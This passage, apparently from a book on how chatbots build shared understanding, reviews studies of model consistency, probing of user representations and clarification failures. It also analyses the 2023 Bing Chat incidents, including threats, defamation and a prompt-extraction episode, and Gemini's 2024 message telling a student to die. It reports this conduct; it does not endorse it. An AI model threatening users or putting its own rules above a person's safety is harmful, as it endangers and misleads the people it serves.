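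Suppose that at the end of the game the model gives a hedgehog a probability of 0.6, a pineapple 0.3 and a cactus 0.1. Two separate draws then have a 1 − (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²), or 54 percent, chance of naming different objects. The transcript and the network's calculations on it are identical before both draws, so neither could have determined the answer. The chatbot's claim to have thought of an object was false, though natural for a player to make. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026) describes a web version of the game that shows this to students. It compares the chatbot's behaviour to a party game described by the physicist John Archibald Wheeler, in which the object emerges from the questions.

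Shanahan and colleagues acknowledge that a developer can easily fix the problem by having the chatbot record its object in text hidden from the user. But this works only if the software keeps that text. Under OpenAI's rule about earlier reasoning, an object recorded only in that reasoning would be gone by the user's second question.

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, tested whether models keep to a secret choice throughout a guessing game. They gave a model ten candidates, either numbers or named things, and told it to pick one secretly and answer another model's questions about it. After each answer, they copied the conversation into a separate branch and asked there which candidate it had picked, so that the check could not affect the game. They set the temperature to zero where possible to keep random sampling from changing the reported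 choice.

Most of the models changed their answer at least once in every game. In games about named things, GPT-4o switched on about 23 percent of turns, although a judge model found no contradictions in GPT-4o's replies to the guesser. DeepSeek-V3.1 switched on 38 percent of turns and contradicted itself in 41 percent of games. The models kept the same answer when the researchers wrote it into the context.

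Versions that reasoned before answering also switched, in some cases more often. Luo and colleagues suspect that these models overthink a simple task. Alternatively, they may have switched because later turns did not include the reasoning in which they made the choice.

Luo and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-14B, to stay close to its first choice. It then switched choices on 14 percent of turns instead of 37, but still contradicted itself in every game. Training it instead on answers from games without contradictions cut the share of games with a contradiction to 14 percent, but it still switched on 32 percent of turns. So sounding consistent and keeping to one choice are partly separate abilities. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones might do better. The researchers also measured each choice by asking the model for it, which shows what the model would say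 but is only indirect evidence of what its network represents.

The role-play account also suggests how to distinguish kinds of false statement. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a model, trained before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup, that calls France the champions. Regenerating the reply should give "France" nearly every time, because that was the correct answer when the training text ended. If the model is making something up, the regenerated answers should differ widely in meaning. A model playing a deceptive character might also give the same answer each time, but that answer should change depending on what the listener already knows.

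Shanahan and colleagues wrote mainly about base models and were unsure how far their account holds after further training. Their twenty-questions example also concerns a secret object that was never written down. A model might lack such an object and still represent much of what the transcript contains.

### Reading the network's internal numbers

Researchers investigate this with probes. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts some fact, such as the user's age, from the numbers inside a network while the network processes a text.

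Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, probed LLaMa2Chat-13B, a fairly small chat model from Meta. They needed conversations with users of known age, gender, education and social status, so they had language models play such users and write 13,900 conversations. They added the beginning of an assistant message to each one, such as "I think the age of this user is", and took the 5,120 numbers that represented its last token at one layer of the network. A probe multiplied each number by a learned weight, added up the results and converted the total into a probability. It picked the right category for 94 to 98 percent of the conversations it had not seen, depending on the attribute.

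These figures are less impressive than they look. In Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, the proposed remedy is to compare every probe with a floor, meaning the accuracy that a simple program reaches from the input text alone:

share of the gap recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg trained classifiers on short sequences of words and letters from Chen and colleagues' conversations, without using a language model, and they predicted the user's attributes with 92 to 98 percent accuracy. For age, the result matched the 98 percent accuracy of the probe, a classifier trained on a language model's internal activations. The models that wrote the conversations had been instructed to make the user's attributes show, and the wording revealed them. Garg concludes that the probes' accuracy neither establishes nor rules out an internal model of the user.

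Unlike Garg, Chen and colleagues also tested whether changing the network's internal numbers would change its replies. While the model composed a reply, they added to those numbers a direction that a probe had learned, such as the one pointing towards low social status. With a suitable set of probes, the replies changed as expected for 93 to 100 percent of the test questions. When a user asked about travelling to Hawaii, the unaltered model's reply included both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers shifted the numbers towards low social status, the model replied that there were no direct flights.

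This is better evidence, because it shows that something in the network can affect replies in the way a model of the user would. The network may still make little use of that direction in ordinary conversation. The test used only 30 questions for each attribute, chosen because the answer might depend on it. GPT-4 judged success by matching two replies to two kinds of user, which it would get right half the time by guessing. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a related method, tested on three models, that uses the model's own multiple-choice answers about the user, right or wrong, to learn a short vector that researchers can read and edit. Editing the vector changes both these answers and the model's replies.

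The clearest case of a network representing a situation comes from Othello, a board game in which placing a disc can flip the opponent's discs. A list of moves therefore does not state which player holds each square. Researchers had trained a small transformer on such lists, and Garg rechecked the claim that it tracks the board. Assuming that each disc still belongs to the player who placed it gives 81 percent accuracy. A probe that classified each square as held by the player about to move, the opponent or nobody was right 99 percent of the time, closing 92 percent of the gap between that baseline and perfect accuracy. The network therefore calculated the effect of the flips, which are not recorded in its input. However, it was trained only on Othello, and a conversation has no complete set of rules for working out its state.

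*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) examines text closer to conversation. It tests three chat models, the largest with 405 billion adjustable numbers, on short stories. In one such story, Anna fills a cup with tea and Paul fills a jug with milk, and neither sees the other do it. To answer what Anna believes is in the cup, a model has to keep the two characters and their objects apart. The researchers found that the models copy a piece of reference information to two places. One copy is an address for what the model will need later, and the other is a pointer that attention can match to that address when a question comes. The models use versions of this "lookback" to connect characters with objects, fetch the answer, and take account of who can see whom.

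The lookback results show that large language models, unlike Cleverbot, can keep track of who did what and who knows about it, at least in short, simple stories.

### Representing a remark and accepting it

Even a perfect representation of the transcript would not amount to common ground, which depends on both speakers. If a model represents a user as poor and so leaves out the direct flights to Hawaii, the user has not accepted that representation and doesn't know it exists. Chen and colleagues built a dashboard that displays the model's estimates of the user beside the chat and lets the user correct them. To give the user the same chance in an ordinary chat, the model would have to state its assumption or ask a question, and researchers have tested how often models do so.

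### How often a rare reply occurs

Because chat services draw tokens at random, almost any reply has some chance of appearing. Suppose a chatbot produces a threatening reply once in 100,000 replies. Over 100 million replies, that makes

100,000,000 × (1 / 100,000) = 1,000

threatening replies, although 99.999 percent of replies contain no threat.

A developer could easily miss a threat that appears in only 1 in 100,000 replies before release. In a test of 1,000 replies, the chance of seeing at least one is 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 percent. To have a 95 percent chance, the developer would need to test about 300,000 replies. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that tests typically use hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in public use handle billions a day.

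Researchers have tried to predict rare failures from small tests. For each query, they estimated the probability of a bad output, such as instructions for making dangerous chemicals, even when none had appeared. They then measured how the highest of these probabilities rose as they tried more queries, and extended the trend. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86 percent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method assumes that the public asks the same kinds of questions as the testers.

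The risk can also vary greatly between conversations even if it averages 1 in 100,000. Suppose that in one conversation in 1,000, every reply has a 1 in 100 chance of being a threat, and that the chance in all other conversations is zero. If all the conversations are equally long, the average is still 1 in 100,000. But a user in one of the risky conversations who regenerated a reply 100 times would have a 63 percent chance of seeing at least one threat. Somebody who typed the same last message into a new chat would probably never see one, because the new chat would lack the earlier part of the transcript.

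## Threats from Bing Chat and Gemini, 2023–2024

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine and opened it to people on a waiting list. Within about a week, users had published conversations in which it insulted them, threatened them or said it loved them. It sometimes called itself Sydney, a codename from its development.

Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) lists what the language model received before each reply: the user's latest message, recent conversation history, the top search results, and a "metaprompt" containing Microsoft's instructions. Bing Chat was using GPT-4 about a month before OpenAI released the model publicly. The published conversations show what the user and the chatbot wrote, but not the metaprompt or the text of the search results.

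### What the chatbot wrote

One of the best-known arguments began when a Reddit user asked Bing Chat for showtimes for the second *Avatar* film. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) reprints highlights of the conversation in *Bing*. The chatbot replied that the film was not out yet and would appear on 16 December 2022. Asked for the current date, it correctly gave 12 February 2023. When the user pointed out the conflict, it kept its claim about the film, apologised for its "mistake" and said the year was 2022. It suggested that the user's phone, which showed 2023, might have a virus. It ended by telling the user to apologise, drop the argument or start a new conversation "with a better attitude".

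The correct date was still in the conversation, so the chatbot had not simply lost it. At one point the user offered reasons to believe "why it is 2022", evidently a slip for 2023, since the chatbot was the one arguing for 2022. A person following the argument would probably have asked which year the user meant, but the chatbot refused to listen to the reasons and called the user confused and rude.

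Another user asked Bing Chat whether it could remember their previous conversation. It claimed to store all its conversations, offered to recall the last one, and printed an empty box. When the user pointed this out, it produced many sentences about not knowing how to remember. Two messages later, it wrote, "Why do I have to be Bing Search?"

The most quoted threat was a reply to Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich who had got the chatbot to print what looked like its instructions and tweeted about them. He gave his name, asked for its honest opinion of him, and asked whether protecting its rules from him was more important than not harming him. The software searched for his name and for "Bing Chat". The reply mentioned his tweets, described him as a potential threat, and ranked protecting its rules above not harming him. It also included the sentence "I will not harm you unless you harm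 me first" and a threat to report him to the authorities if he tried to hack the chatbot again.

Matt O'Brien, an Associated Press reporter, questioned Bing Chat about its factual errors. GBH's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some crazy and unhinged things* (2023) describes how the chatbot escalated from complaining about news coverage to insulting O'Brien's appearance and then comparing him to dictators. O'Brien writes in *Is Bing too belligerent?* that it also claimed to have evidence connecting him to a murder in the 1990s.

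Kevin Roose, a columnist at the New York Times, talked to Bing Chat for two hours. Fox News reports that he asked whether it had a "shadow self", Carl Jung's term for the parts of themselves that people suppress. The chatbot answered that if it had one, it would be tired of being confined to chat mode. It also said it wanted to steal nuclear codes and engineer a pandemic. It repeatedly told Roose that it loved him and, as Fortune (2023) reported, said that his spouse did not love him.

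These replies came at very different points in their conversations.

| Conversation | Reply | User messages up to that reply |
|---|---|---|
| Von Hagen | Puts its rules above not harming him | 1 |
| Lost memory | Repeats that it does not know how to remember | 3 |
| Associated Press | Becomes defensive about past errors | "a handful" |
| *Avatar* | Accuses the user of wasting its time | at least 8 |
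| *Avatar* | Demands an apology or an end to the argument | at least 12 |
| Roose | Declares its love | somewhere in a two-hour conversation |

The figures for *Avatar* are minimums because Willison prints only highlights. Von Hagen's message probably opened a new conversation. The reply begins "Hello, this is Bing", and under the instructions he had extracted, Bing was to introduce itself that way only at the start of a conversation.

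### Microsoft's explanations and its turn limit

Microsoft responded on 15 February with *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post about the first week of testing. The company said that in sessions of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive or users could provoke it into an unintended tone. It explained that a very long session could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes reflected the tone of the user's messages. Microsoft added that the second problem took a lot of prompting, so most people would not encounter it.

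Two days later, in another post titled *The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft limited users to five turns per session and 50 per day. A turn was one question and one reply. The company reported that most people found their answer within five turns and that only about 1 percent of conversations had 50 or more messages.

Three of the cases in the table began well before the fifteenth question, and O'Brien made the same objection at the time. So a long session was not necessary for a strange reply. It may still have made one more likely, but published conversations cannot show whether it did, because a long conversation contains more replies that could go wrong. If one reply in 1,000 is hostile regardless of when it comes, the chance of at least one is 0.5 percent in 5 turns and 4.9 percent in 50. A limit on session length helps only if the risk per reply rises during a conversation. Otherwise, a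 person who spread 50 turns over ten short sessions would receive just as many hostile replies on average.

There is some reason to think that hostile replies became more likely as a conversation went on. A hostile reply stays in the conversation history, where it makes another one more likely. *Microsoft's angry Bing chatbot is just mimicking the conversations it sees*, in The National, quotes Graham Neubig of Carnegie Mellon University, who expected a conversation that had turned angry to stay angry. In the *Avatar* argument, the chatbot repeated its own complaints almost word for word from one reply to the next. To measure the effect, Microsoft would have to count how many of the conversations that reached a given turn without a hostile reply received their first one at that turn. Neither of its February posts gives these figures.

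Mirroring fits some of the cases better than others. Von Hagen's question mentioned harm, and the reply used the same word. In the *Avatar* argument, the user wrote "trust me on this one", and the chatbot's reply repeated the phrase. But that user was mostly polite and claimed good intentions throughout, while the chatbot's replies grew angrier. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told O'Brien that it was disingenuous to treat the failures as a matter of tone, because the chatbot sometimes defamed people and could suggest that users harm others.

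Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, blamed Roose's line of questioning, telling him that the more a user teased the model down a "hallucinatory path", the further it moved from reality (Mollman, 2023). Roose had admitted trying to push the system out of its comfort zone. This may explain the nuclear codes, but it doesn't explain an argument about cinema times.

Willison suggested that the instructions might have dropped out of the context in long conversations. In April, Microsoft described the software as sending these instructions, called the metaprompt, with every message, which makes his explanation less likely. If the software already worked this way in February, the user's early messages could have dropped out while the instructions remained. Losing either the instructions or the early messages could not explain a threat in the first reply.

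Von Hagen's case suggests that search was another cause. When his conversation had only just begun, the software added web text about the chatbot to the context, including his tweets about its rules. Another user later gave the chatbot a link to Willison's article, and it replied that the article was fiction and that Willison had made up the conversation. Once news sites had described Bing as threatening, any search for its name could give the model such a description to continue.

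The hostility may be older than the news coverage. In November 2022, Deepa Gupta, a user in India, posted on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot called Sydney had told him "you are irrelevant and doomed". Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, could not confirm that the replies were authentic. Microsoft acknowledged only that it had tested the Sydney chat feature in India from late 2020, using earlier models. If the replies are genuine, articles about Bing's outbursts cannot have caused them, because those articles had not yet been written.

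Microsoft raised the limit from five turns to six within days, and to ten on 8 March (Digital Trends, *Microsoft tests the daily turn limit of Bing Chat once again*, 2023). By the end of March it was 20 (Tech Newsday, *Microsoft increases Bing Chat’s session limit*, 2023), so users could again pass the fifteenth question. Among other changes, the chatbot declined to discuss itself from 17 February, which would have cut short most of the conversations described above. Any improvement after that date could have come from the refusals, the limit or changes to the model.

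### Instructions, training or corpus

ChatGPT was already in wide use, and O'Brien found it far less likely than Bing to insult people. Both chatbots were built on models from the same company, so an explanation of Bing's behaviour has to account for this difference.

Willison half-seriously proposed that the threats came from the chatbot's instructions, which, in the text that von Hagen extracted, tell it to be "positive, interesting, entertaining and engaging". Several people had obtained nearly the same text by different methods, which suggests that much of it was genuine. In *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, contributors disagreed about how much was genuine. One thought the leaked versions mixed real instructions with invented ones, because some of the instructions described abilities the system could not have had. Another had reproduced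 the text many times and found that it changed when Microsoft updated Bing.

The reply to von Hagen closely follows parts of the leaked text. It calls the rules "confidential and permanent" and mentions refusing to write creative content for influential politicians, activists or heads of state, which had nothing to do with his question. The leaked instructions probably supplied some of this wording, but they don't tell the chatbot to threaten anyone, and they call for harmless alternatives when a request is harmful.

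A second possible explanation is incomplete post-training. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT using people's ratings of its replies, and Willison suspected that Microsoft had relied on written instructions instead. A LessWrong commenter argued that Bing used a GPT-4 model hurriedly trained on sample dialogues, without the rating stage, and later declared this confirmed. Microsoft confirmed in April that the model was GPT-4, but this does not establish how much post-training it had received. The commenter also cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had warned Microsoft before the launch that the model needed more training to reduce bizarre replies. If accurate, the report is the best public evidence for this explanation. The post that opened the LessWrong discussion raised the more worrying possibility that such behaviour is harder to train out of larger models.

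Others pointed to the training data. Neubig thought the chatbot was imitating conversations from the internet, and Laurent Daudet of the French company LightOn suspected that its training data included exchanges that had turned aggressive. Willison thought it had absorbed too much science fiction. A model could have learned to write such lines from this text, but ChatGPT's training data presumably contained plenty of arguments and science fiction too, so the data alone does not explain why Bing was worse.

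The three explanations are compatible. A model could learn hostile dialogue from its corpus, keep too much of that tendency after weak post-training, and produce hostile replies when an instruction, a search result or an argumentative user makes them a likely continuation. This combination fits the evidence better than any single cause, though mostly because each cause alone leaves some of it unexplained.

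Microsoft and OpenAI could have separated the causes by experiment. They could have given the model von Hagen's question thousands of times, with and without the instructions, and again with his tweets replaced by neutral search results. A large drop in threats in one condition would have shown that the missing text mattered. They could then have kept all the text the same and compared versions of GPT-4 with different amounts of post-training. The corpus would have been the hardest to test, because they would have had to pretrain another model without the suspect material. Microsoft already had some of the necessary tools. By April it was using one program to play the user and GPT-4 to label the simulated conversations for harmful content.

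### Gemini's message to a student

In November 2024 Google's chatbot Gemini told Vidhay Reddy, a 29-year-old graduate student in Michigan, to die. CBS News' *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message* reports that he was using it for homework, with his sister beside him. The message addressed him as "human", called him "a burden on society" and ended, "Please die. Please." Reddy told CBS News that the message scared him for more than a day.

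A relative posted screenshots on Reddit with a link to the conversation. According to *Google Gemini sends threatening message to student* (2024), the conversation began with a question about the difficulties older people have in earning money after retirement. The Hindu's *Google’s AI chatbot Gemini verbally abused user, told them to die* reports that it moved on to elderly care and elder abuse. PC Gamer's *Google's Gemini AI tells user trying to get help with their homework* describes normal answers until about the twentieth question. That question mentioned children raised by their grandparents, and Gemini replied to it with the threat.

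Microsoft attributed Bing's behavior to long conversations and to mirroring of the user's tone. The first explanation fits this case, but the second does not, because reports describe no hostility from the student. Discussing elder abuse and the cost of care may have made text about burdens on society slightly more likely, but many people must have discussed those subjects with chatbots without receiving such a message.

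Google told CBS News that language models can sometimes give "non-sensical responses" and that it had taken action to prevent similar ones. It also acknowledged that Gemini's reply broke its policies, according to Windows Central's *You are a stain on the universe. Please die*. "Non-sensical" is a poor description of the message, which is grammatical, stays on one subject and addresses a particular reader. In its statement, Google didn't explain why the model produced the message or what the company changed.

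Notebookcheck adds that Gemini had offered three versions of the reply and that the other two were harmless. If so, the conversation did not make a threat inevitable, but how likely one was remains unclear. Suppose each version had the same independent probability p of being hostile. The conversation became famous because one version was hostile, so only the other two provide evidence about p. The chance that both are harmless is (1 − p)², which is above 5 percent for any p below about 0.78. The threat may therefore have been a rare result of random sampling or the most likely reply at that point in the conversation.

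Two days after the original message, someone posted screenshots in which a user answered it with "But I don't want to" and Gemini drafted further messages urging death. PPC Land's *Google's Gemini AI model generates harmful messages urging user self-harm* (2024) describes the screenshots but does not say whether anyone had verified them. Even if genuine, they reveal little about the first message, because by then the conversation contained a hostile character for the model to continue.

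Outsiders could rerun the public questions, but not with the same model version, hidden instructions and safety filters. If a thousand attempts produced no threat, such replies might be too rare to appear in that many attempts, or Google might have fixed the problem before the test. Only Google could rerun the questions under the original conditions, and it has published no such test.

### Reading a threatening transcript

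Missing text is the most common problem with published conversations. A screenshot may begin after the user has asked for a threat, and even a full conversation omits instructions and search results. Hostile lines can also disappear. O'Brien saw Bing produce a toxic answer that was replaced within seconds by a fact about a breakfast cereal mascot. A link to a conversation on the chatbot company's own site, as in Gemini's case, is harder to fake than a screenshot. Willison judged the *Avatar* screenshots genuine partly because they resembled other reports, but such resemblance becomes weaker evidence as examples spread and hoaxers learn what to imitate.

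Some of the threatening replies followed from what the user had asked. Von Hagen asked the chatbot to choose between its rules and his safety, so a reply about harming him was on topic. Roose, in a passage quoted on LessWrong, described the scenario as "completely hypothetical" and asked for the shadow self's "ultimate fantasy", so a dark answer was role-play he had requested. No comparable request preceded the outburst about the date or Gemini's message, so those two are better evidence of a fault in the system.

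The number of replies the user generated before choosing one to publish also matters, because a threat that appears in nine out of ten attempts indicates a different problem from one that appears once in a thousand. Asking the chatbot afterwards doesn't help. When O'Brien asked Bing for comment, it replied that it did not recall comparing anyone to Hitler. A model would probably write this if the earlier conversation were not in its context.

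Bing could only search the web and print text, so its threat to report von Hagen was empty. It also told journalists at the Verge that it had spied on Microsoft's developers through their webcams, which Axios' *Bing chatbot's freakouts show AI's wild side* described as almost certainly impossible. The false murder accusation and the message to Reddy, however, could do harm through words alone.

A model's inability to carry out a threat does not settle whether anything in it resembled an intention. The earlier argument about Cleverbot depended on the wording of a stored reply having no influence on its selection, and this is not true of a language model. One contributor to the LessWrong discussion held that a model could write a sentence about killing someone without calculating anything about killing them. Another would have bet against real intent in Bing's threats, but objected that nobody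 could reliably tell a meaningless threat from planning. A third thought the distinction might matter less in a system that can send requests to other computers. Once the threat is part of the context, the model's next action may be whatever a character who had made that threat would do. Researchers later tested this kind of risk by giving models access to email and an opportunity to blackmail someone.

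## How well language models establish shared understanding, 2023–2026

In the argument over the *Avatar* film, Bing Chat did not ask which year the user meant. One conversation can't show how often language models miss a chance to clarify what a user means. Since 2023 researchers have been counting these missed chances, first in single replies and later across whole conversations.

### Replies compared with a human expert's

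Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, used typed conversations between two people, one of whom acted as an expert offering emotional support, teaching English or asking for a donation to charity. They took 100 conversations of each kind. At each of the expert's turns, they gave GPT-3.5 the real conversation up to that point and told it to play the expert and write the next message, so the human and the model were responding to the same history.

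They counted clarifying questions, which check what the other person meant; follow-up questions, which ask for more on the assumption that the meaning is clear; and acknowledgements such as "I see". In one lesson, a student described being the leader of the class, like a president or mayor, and the teacher asked, "Oh, like a head girl?" This is a clarifying question, like "Duveen?" in the London-Lund recording. GPT-3.5 instead replied that leading a class is a big responsibility.

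Shaikh and colleagues report that the model's messages were 77.5 percent less likely than the humans' to contain one of these acts. That figure averages the differences for follow-ups (64.3 percent), acknowledgements (83.4 percent) and clarifications (84.8 percent). The rates they give for each dataset imply smaller differences, of about 50 percent for follow-ups and 76 percent for acknowledgements. In emotional support, humans asked follow-up questions in 27.9 percent of their messages and the model in 10.8 percent, but in the English lessons the rates were nearly equal, at 12.0 and 11.6 percent. Even humans asked clarifying questions in at most 3.8 percent of their messages, and GPT-3.5 asked none outside the lessons.

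The counting method put models that write long messages at a disadvantage. Each message received only one label, and a message counted as an acknowledgement only if it did nothing else. A reply that began "I understand" and then gave advice did not count, though the reader might well have felt understood.

A model could also ask as many questions as a person but at the wrong moments. To check this, the researchers used Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

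κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If a human and a model each asked follow-up questions at random, at their rates for emotional support, they would match on about 67 percent of turns, mostly because neither asked one. The reported kappa of 0.12 corresponds to a match on about 71 percent. Two humans given the same conversations had an average kappa of just under 0.4 across the three acts, so people also differ about when to ask, though much less.

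Telling GPT-3.5 to ask more questions did not solve the problem. In emotional support conversations, follow-up questions rose to 42.3 percent of its messages, far above the human rate, but agreement (kappa) reached only 0.26. For clarifying questions, agreement was slightly below chance.

### What preference training rewards

Shaikh and colleagues suspected that preference training, the part of post-training that relies on ratings, discourages models from asking questions. They trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, first on sample conversations and then on pairs of answers marked as better and worse. They tested ten versions from each stage.

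Agreement with the human supporters showed no trend during the first stage. During the second, it fell for all three acts as training went on, with correlations between −0.70 and −0.89. Not every act became rarer, however. Follow-ups dropped from 20.0 to 16.0 percent of messages, but acknowledgements rose from 12.1 to 19.1 percent, well above the human rate of 12.9 percent. In another family of models, trained on preferences collected from people, the acts became rarer by an average of 7 or 12 percent, depending on the training method, and agreement fell by about 40 percent. There is therefore stronger evidence that preference training worsens a model's timing than that it makes every kind of grounding rarer.

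The comparison data may help explain this. In the collection used for Mistral, 13.8 percent of the preferred answers contained a question, compared with 18.4 percent of the rejected ones. Raters see only a request and two replies, not how the conversation would continue after either one.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a cover letter without naming the job. The chatbot could write a generic letter or ask what the job is. A rater who sees only that first reply might give the letter 6 out of 10 and the question 3, since the question hasn't produced a letter. If the conversation continued, the person would name the job and might get a letter worth 9. Training on single replies compares 6 with 3, which makes the generic letter more likely next time. Training on whole conversations would compare 6 with 9 and favor the question.

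This explanation fits the data, but Shaikh and colleagues did not test it by retraining the model with the preference against questions reversed. Their conversations were in English and mostly between paid participants. The model wrote only one message at a time, so it never had to continue a conversation after a bad guess.

### Conversations from real services

In a second study, *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) examined logs of people using ChatGPT and Bing Chat and compared them with MultiWOZ, a collection of dialogues in which a person played the assistant. GPT-4o-mini labelled the turns, and three of the researchers checked its labels against their own on 30 dialogues.

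According to their summary, language models were three times less likely than humans to start a clarification. That figure compares the models, which clarified something in 2 percent of their turns, with their own users, who did so in 6 percent. The people who played the assistant in MultiWOZ also clarified in 2 percent of their turns, so by this measure the models asked about as often as humans doing the same job.

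The models may still have asked too few questions for these conversations. Corrections and rewordings made up about 23 percent of users' turns with the models, but only 7 percent of users' turns with human assistants. As the researchers point out, the tasks differed between the collections of conversations, so some of this gap may come from what people were asking for. Among people who used ChatGPT more than once, 10.7 percent of sessions began with the user correcting or rewording a request from the previous half hour.

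The difference in follow-ups is larger. Users of the chatbots made 15.6 times as many follow-up requests as the models did, while users in MultiWOZ made only 1.7 times as many as their human assistants. Part of this difference comes from the roles, because the label covers requests like "Can you make it longer?", which an assistant has little reason to make. The models wrote more than the user had asked for in 45 percent of their turns, compared with 5 percent for the human assistants. A long answer that covers several possible meanings of a request can make a clarifying question unnecessary, but the user then has to find the relevant part.

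### Whether early failures cause later ones

In the ChatGPT logs, the probability that a user had to deal with a misunderstanding in a given turn was 0.12 at the start, and 0.30 if the user had also dealt with one in the turn before. For Bing Chat, the probabilities were 0.08 and 0.32. Shaikh and colleagues describe the failures as compounding, which suggests that one misunderstanding causes the next.

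The same figures could arise without any such effect. Suppose that a fifth of conversations are about something the model handles badly, so that each turn has a 40 percent chance of trouble, and that in the rest the chance is 5 percent. The overall rate is

0.2 × 0.40 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.12

Two-thirds of the turns with trouble come from the difficult conversations, because 0.08 of the 0.12 does. After one such turn, the chance of another is therefore

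(2/3) × 0.40 + (1/3) × 0.05 ≈ 0.28

This is close to the observed 0.30, even though no failure in this example affects any other. An early failure does predict later ones, so a service could use it to decide when to step in. The logs aren't enough to determine whether the early failure causes the later ones.

Some requests seem to lead to trouble whatever the reply. The researchers trained a small model to predict, from the user's message alone, whether the user's next message would deal with a misunderstanding, ask for more or do neither. It scored 0.61 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. This is a weak result, but the model had to predict the user's reaction to a reply without being given that reply.

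They then used these predictions to build RIFTS, a test with 1,740 real opening messages. Some, such as "I need to remove a heart", call for a clarifying question, some for a follow-up and some for a plain answer. The models they tested, which included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the reasoning model o3-mini, chose the right kind of reply 23 percent of the time on average, less than the 33 percent expected from choosing at random. The models answered plainly in 96 percent of the cases where that was right, but asked the appropriate kind of question in only 2 percent of the others.

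A model can score low on RIFTS and still give users what they want. The test counts "What causes tailbone pain?" as a message that needs clarification, but many people who type it would be happy with a list of common causes. Adding an instruction to ask a question whenever the predictor expected trouble raised a small Llama model's score to 54 percent. The same kind of predictor had helped to choose the test messages, so the gain would probably be smaller elsewhere. Still, the result shows that a model can ask questions far more often than it does by default.

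### An instruction in instalments

Failing to ask a clarifying question matters most if the model can't recover from a wrong guess. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) tested whether models can recover, using tasks that models usually solve when they receive all the information at once. They took 600 instructions for six kinds of task, including writing code, searching databases and solving school mathematics problems, and split each instruction into pieces. The first piece gave the general aim, and each later piece added one fact.

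In one problem, a boy called Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour while 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the task is to work out how long he needs to have 60. In the split version, the user begins, "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" In later turns, the user mentions that Jay is preparing to fight his sister, then how many snowballs he makes an hour, how many he wants, and how fast they melt.

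GPT-4o-mini played the user. At each turn, it chose the piece of the instruction that best fitted the conversation, rephrased it naturally and revealed nothing else. The model being tested did not know it would receive the instruction in pieces. It could ask questions or attempt an answer at any point, and the conversation ended when it answered correctly or the pieces ran out. The model so often had several attempts, whereas a model given the full instruction had one. The researchers ran every task ten times on each of 15 models, producing more than 200,000 conversations.

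Every model did worse on every task when it received the instruction in pieces. Laban and Hayashi summarise the result as a fall from 90 to 65 percent, but the drop in their detailed scores is larger. On the four tasks with right or wrong answers, scores average about 84 percent with the full instruction and 49 percent with the pieces. Across all six tasks, the models lost an average of 39 percent of their original score. Stronger models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost about as large a share as small ones, and so did the two reasoning models.

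The models kept 95 percent of their original performance when they received all the pieces as a list in a single message, so rewording the instructions cannot explain the loss.

### A guess that later turns do not undo

The following invented replies to the snowball problem show how a model might go wrong. The model could start by assuming that Jay needs 30 snowballs and makes one a minute, and answer that he will be ready in half an hour. When the user gives Jay's real speed, the model corrects its answer to an hour and a half, and when the user mentions 60 snowballs, to three hours. So far, it has replaced each assumption with a fact.

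The user then tells the model that 8 snowballs melt each hour. In three hours 24 melt, and Jay needs 24/20, or 1.2 hours, to replace them, so the model adds 1.2 to its previous answer of 3 and gives 4.2 hours. But snowballs keep melting during the extra time. Jay makes 20 an hour and loses 8, a gain of 12, so he needs 60/12, or 5 hours. The user supplied every fact needed and the model used them all, but it adjusted its previous answer when it should have discarded it and started again.

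Laban and Hayashi describe a conversation of this kind, in which Llama 3.1 8B had to work out the total calories in some pastries. At the first turn, before it had the details, the model described four pastries unrelated to the problem. It later kept adjusting its calculations for these pastries along with the real ones. Its final answer gave the calories for the mini blueberry muffins alone instead of the total of 85,000.

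In the coding and mathematics tasks, models scored 30.9 on average when they first attempted an answer in the opening fifth of a conversation, and 64.4 when they waited until the last fifth. The models chose when to answer, so this comparison does not prove that early attempts caused the failures. Some problems may be harder and also lead models to answer hastily. But later answers did contain traces of earlier ones. Correct programs written over several turns were 27 percent longer on average than correct programs written in a single turn.

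The results also varied a great deal from run to run. Laban and Hayashi separate this from a loss of ability by using percentiles of the ten scores for each instruction:

aptitude = 90th percentile

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Aptitude fell by 16 percent when the instructions came in pieces, and unreliability more than doubled. The researchers conclude that the models mostly became less reliable, not less able. But on tasks scored right or wrong, the measures partly guarantee this result. If a model goes from solving a problem in all ten runs to solving it in six, its 90th percentile score stays at 100 and its 10th percentile score falls from 100 to 0, so all of the loss counts as unreliability.

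Setting the temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness, cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 points when the model received the full instruction at once. When the instruction was spread over several turns, unreliability stayed at about 30 points. A single different token in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

### Restating what the user has said

Laban and Hayashi tried two remedies on two of the models. In the first, the user repeated all the earlier pieces each time they added a new one. In the second, the user gave the pieces one at a time as before, then listed them all in a final message. The scores below are averages for the four right-or-wrong tasks.

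| How the model received the instruction | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
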